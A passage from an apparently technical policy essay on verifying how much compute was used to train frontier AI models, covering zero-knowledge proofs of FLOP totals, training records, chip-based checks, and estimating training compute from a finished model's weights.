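Most of these methods let the verifier see confidential data or weights. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this, since they show that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that the developer commit to a maximum number of FLOP before training. The proof for each training step would add that step's FLOP to a running total and show that the total was still below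 the maximum. Devices on the network would record traffic between machines so that the developer couldn't invent a consistent history. The auditor would choose what to check only after the developer had committed to its records.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model and that a deployable prototype is about 36 months away, and they list 13 open problems. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the backward pass of a model with even a million parameters, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol by Choi and colleagues doesn't suit reinforcement learning either, because the model generates its data during training and nobody can fix the data's order beforehand.

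### Whether records make weight forensics unnecessary

If records were trustworthy and complete, a verifier would hardly need to estimate compute from weights. Shavit's framework contains no such estimate, because an authentic record already shows the data and settings of the run. An exact count from records is better than an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of three. Money spent on calibration models could instead pay for secure chips and inspectors. Relying on the estimator could also give governments an excuse to delay requiring records, even though an adaptive evader may be able to defeat it.

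But many models have no such records. Developers trained today's models before these systems existed, and nobody can add random snapshots to a finished run. A developer with a hidden cluster won't keep records for inspectors. Someone may publish weights anonymously or under a false description. In these cases the weights may be the only evidence, and an estimate can help a verifier decide which developer to question first.

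The record systems are not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, states could circumvent checks based on chips and attached devices. They consider whistleblower programmes and interviews closer to ready, but a witness may know that a secret run took place without knowing how many tokens it used. An estimate from the weights could show whether the witness's account is plausible.

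Partial records would also make the estimate more accurate. A verified learning-rate schedule and data mixture remove two of the worst nuisance variables, and the verifier can use checkpoints from the same run to measure how its signatures changed with training. If a developer supplies an apparently valid record of 12 trillion tokens, the verifier can extrapolate those trends to 12 trillion tokens and compare the result with the finished model. If the finished model's signatures indicate much more training than that, the verifier would have reason to look for a missing segment or check whether the recorded run produced the submitted weights.
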